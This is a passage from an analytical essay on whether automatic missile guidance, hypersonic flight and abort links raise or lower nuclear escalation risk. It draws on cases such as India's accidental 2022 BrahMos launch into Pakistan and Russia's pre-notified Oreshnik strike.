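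Precise machine guidance can also prevent this kind of accident. A conventional target might be 500 metres from a nuclear weapons store. By Washburn's formula, a missile with a CEP of 300 metres has about a 15% chance of missing its target by at least 500 metres in any direction. With a CEP of 30 metres, the chance is practically zero. So a self-steering missile is safer near a nuclear site than an inaccurate one if its coordinates are right and it keeps to its assigned target, but letting it pick a different target is dangerous.

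Attacks on nuclear-related sites have so far led to less escalation than the theory might suggest. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. American officials told Ukraine they were worried, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, either then or after the raid on its bombers a year later. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow therefore had little reason to read the damage as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The same damage during a war with the United States would be far more frightening.

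### Where is it going, and what is it carrying?

In *Silver Bullet?* (2013), a study of fast American conventional weapons, Acton distinguishes three things an observer may get wrong about a missile: whether its warhead is nuclear, which country it is heading for, and whether it is aimed at that country's nuclear or conventional forces.

Manoeuvre mainly affects the last two. Once a ballistic missile's motors stop, radar operators can use its path to predict roughly where it will land. A hypersonic glider can still turn, and if it changes course by 30 degrees with 2,000 kilometres to go, it lands about 1,000 kilometres from where it first seemed to be heading, which is farther than the distance from Pyongyang to Beijing. Chinese officers watching an American glider fly towards North Korea could therefore not be sure that it would land there.

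Radar operators would find a hypersonic missile just as hard to interpret if a person were steering it. They see its speed, height and direction, but can't tell from these whether a human or a computer ordered a turn. The warhead is uncertain because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional one, and the warning is short because the missile flies fast and low. This is a strong argument against blaming automatic guidance for the ambiguity of hypersonic weapons.

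Automatic target selection does make it harder for an attacker to tell the other side credibly what a missile will hit. During a crisis, the attacker may want to phone the other capital and explain that the missile is going to a particular airfield, but it can say so truthfully only if it knows. If the missile will choose its target after it arrives, the attacker can at best name the search area and promise that the software will keep the missile inside it, which is harder to believe.

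Advance notice can lower the risk of escalation even with a very fast missile. The Oreshnik ballistic missile that Russia fired at Dnipro in November 2024 could carry nuclear warheads, flew without human guidance, and probably could not have been recalled. Russia warned the United States beforehand through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risks, 30 minutes before launch according to the Kremlin. American officers who saw the large missile rise therefore did not have to guess whether a nuclear war had begun.

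Russia has also fired many dual-capable Iskander and Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine without setting off a nuclear exchange. People evidently judge what a missile is carrying from context as well as radar tracks, although a nuclear-armed defender with minutes to decide would have more to lose by guessing wrong.

### Calling off an attack

Leaders sometimes change their minds after approving an attack. In June 2019, President Trump approved strikes on Iran and cancelled them shortly before they were due, with aircraft reportedly already in the air but no missiles fired. On 24 June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had begun, he pressed Israel to turn its aircraft around. Israel said it hit a radar installation near Tehran and held back from further strikes. If Israel had already fired ballistic missiles at the other targets, his request would have come too late to stop those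 strikes.

How useful recall is depends on the flight time. Suppose a good reason to call off the attack arises at random, on average once a day. The chance that one arises during the flight is then about 2% for a half-hour flight, 8% for a two-hour cruise missile flight and 28% for an eight-hour bomber mission. Such reasons might arise more often in a crisis, but the order would stay the same. Recall is most useful for slow weapons, which have more time to receive the signal, and least useful for hypersonic ones.

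An attacker who recalls a missile also has to convince the other side that it has done so. Satellites may detect a ballistic missile within a minute or so of launch, and the defender may begin to respond while the attacker is still deciding whether to abort. Destroying the missile in flight does not stop weapons the defender has already fired. The defender has reason to doubt a message that the attack has been aborted, because a dishonest attacker would send the same message to delay retaliation.

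Most conventional attacks come in waves, so leaders can usually stop the next wave even if they can't recall the missiles already in flight. Stopping further launches is a large part of ending a war, and it depends on orders reaching the launch crews rather than the missiles.

### Six minutes and 46 seconds

The most useful real case is from 9 March 2022, when an Indian Air Force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The Pakistani military said it carried no live warhead. It damaged property but killed nobody.

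Pakistan's air force said it had tracked the missile from near Sirsa in northern India. The missile first headed southwest towards an Indian firing range, then turned towards Pakistan. The air force said the flight lasted 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace, at a height that airliners use.

India knew, or could quickly have found out, that the launch was a mistake, but Pakistan could tell only that something fast had crossed the border. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed amiss. According to Pakistan, India did not use the military hotline to explain. India publicly admitted the accident on 11 March, the day after Pakistan announced the intrusion.

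India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry later found that officers had departed from procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. The air force said in court papers, which Indian newspapers reported in 2024, that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the guidance system caused the launch. The public still has no full explanation of the turn, but a programmed route would account for it.

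Pakistan's foreign ministry asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. India does not appear to have answered publicly. With a working abort link, the crew would have had about three minutes to report the launch, get permission and send the code before the missile crossed the border. That seems possible if they had practised it. If they had destroyed the missile after four minutes, the pieces would have fallen on Pakistan, which would still have been an intrusion and might have looked like a failed attack.

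India's mistaken launch is the best kind of case for an abort function, because the usual reasons against an abort link for nuclear missiles are much weaker here. The crew would have known at once that the launch was wrong, nobody was jamming them, and the missile was conventional, so a stolen abort code would not have put India's nuclear deterrent at risk.

A phone call would also have helped, and it would have needed no new equipment. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other immediately of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but India regards BrahMos as a conventional missile. Their 2005 agreement on announcing missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

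A missile can also have a harmless target by default. The United States and Russia announced in 1994 that they would stop aiming their nuclear missiles at each other, and American missiles have since been set to land in the open ocean if launched by accident. Crews can load wartime targets quickly, so this does little to slow a deliberate attack. In an accidental launch, though, accurate machine guidance is an advantage because it takes the missile to an empty patch of sea.

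### The same missile, fired on purpose

During a four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos missiles, this time deliberately. One target was Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times quoted a former American official as saying that Pakistan's deepest fear was losing its nuclear command, and that the strike could have been read as a warning that India was able to destroy it.

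Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political reason to stress the danger, and Pakistan's officers must already have known that India was fighting with conventional weapons. Still, his account includes most of what Acton worried about: a fast missile, some doubt about its warhead, and a conventional target near a nuclear one.

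An Indian officer steering the missile by video would not have given Pakistan any more time. An abort link would not have changed much either, since India meant to hit the base. People made the decision that mattered, to put Nur Khan on the target list, before launch.
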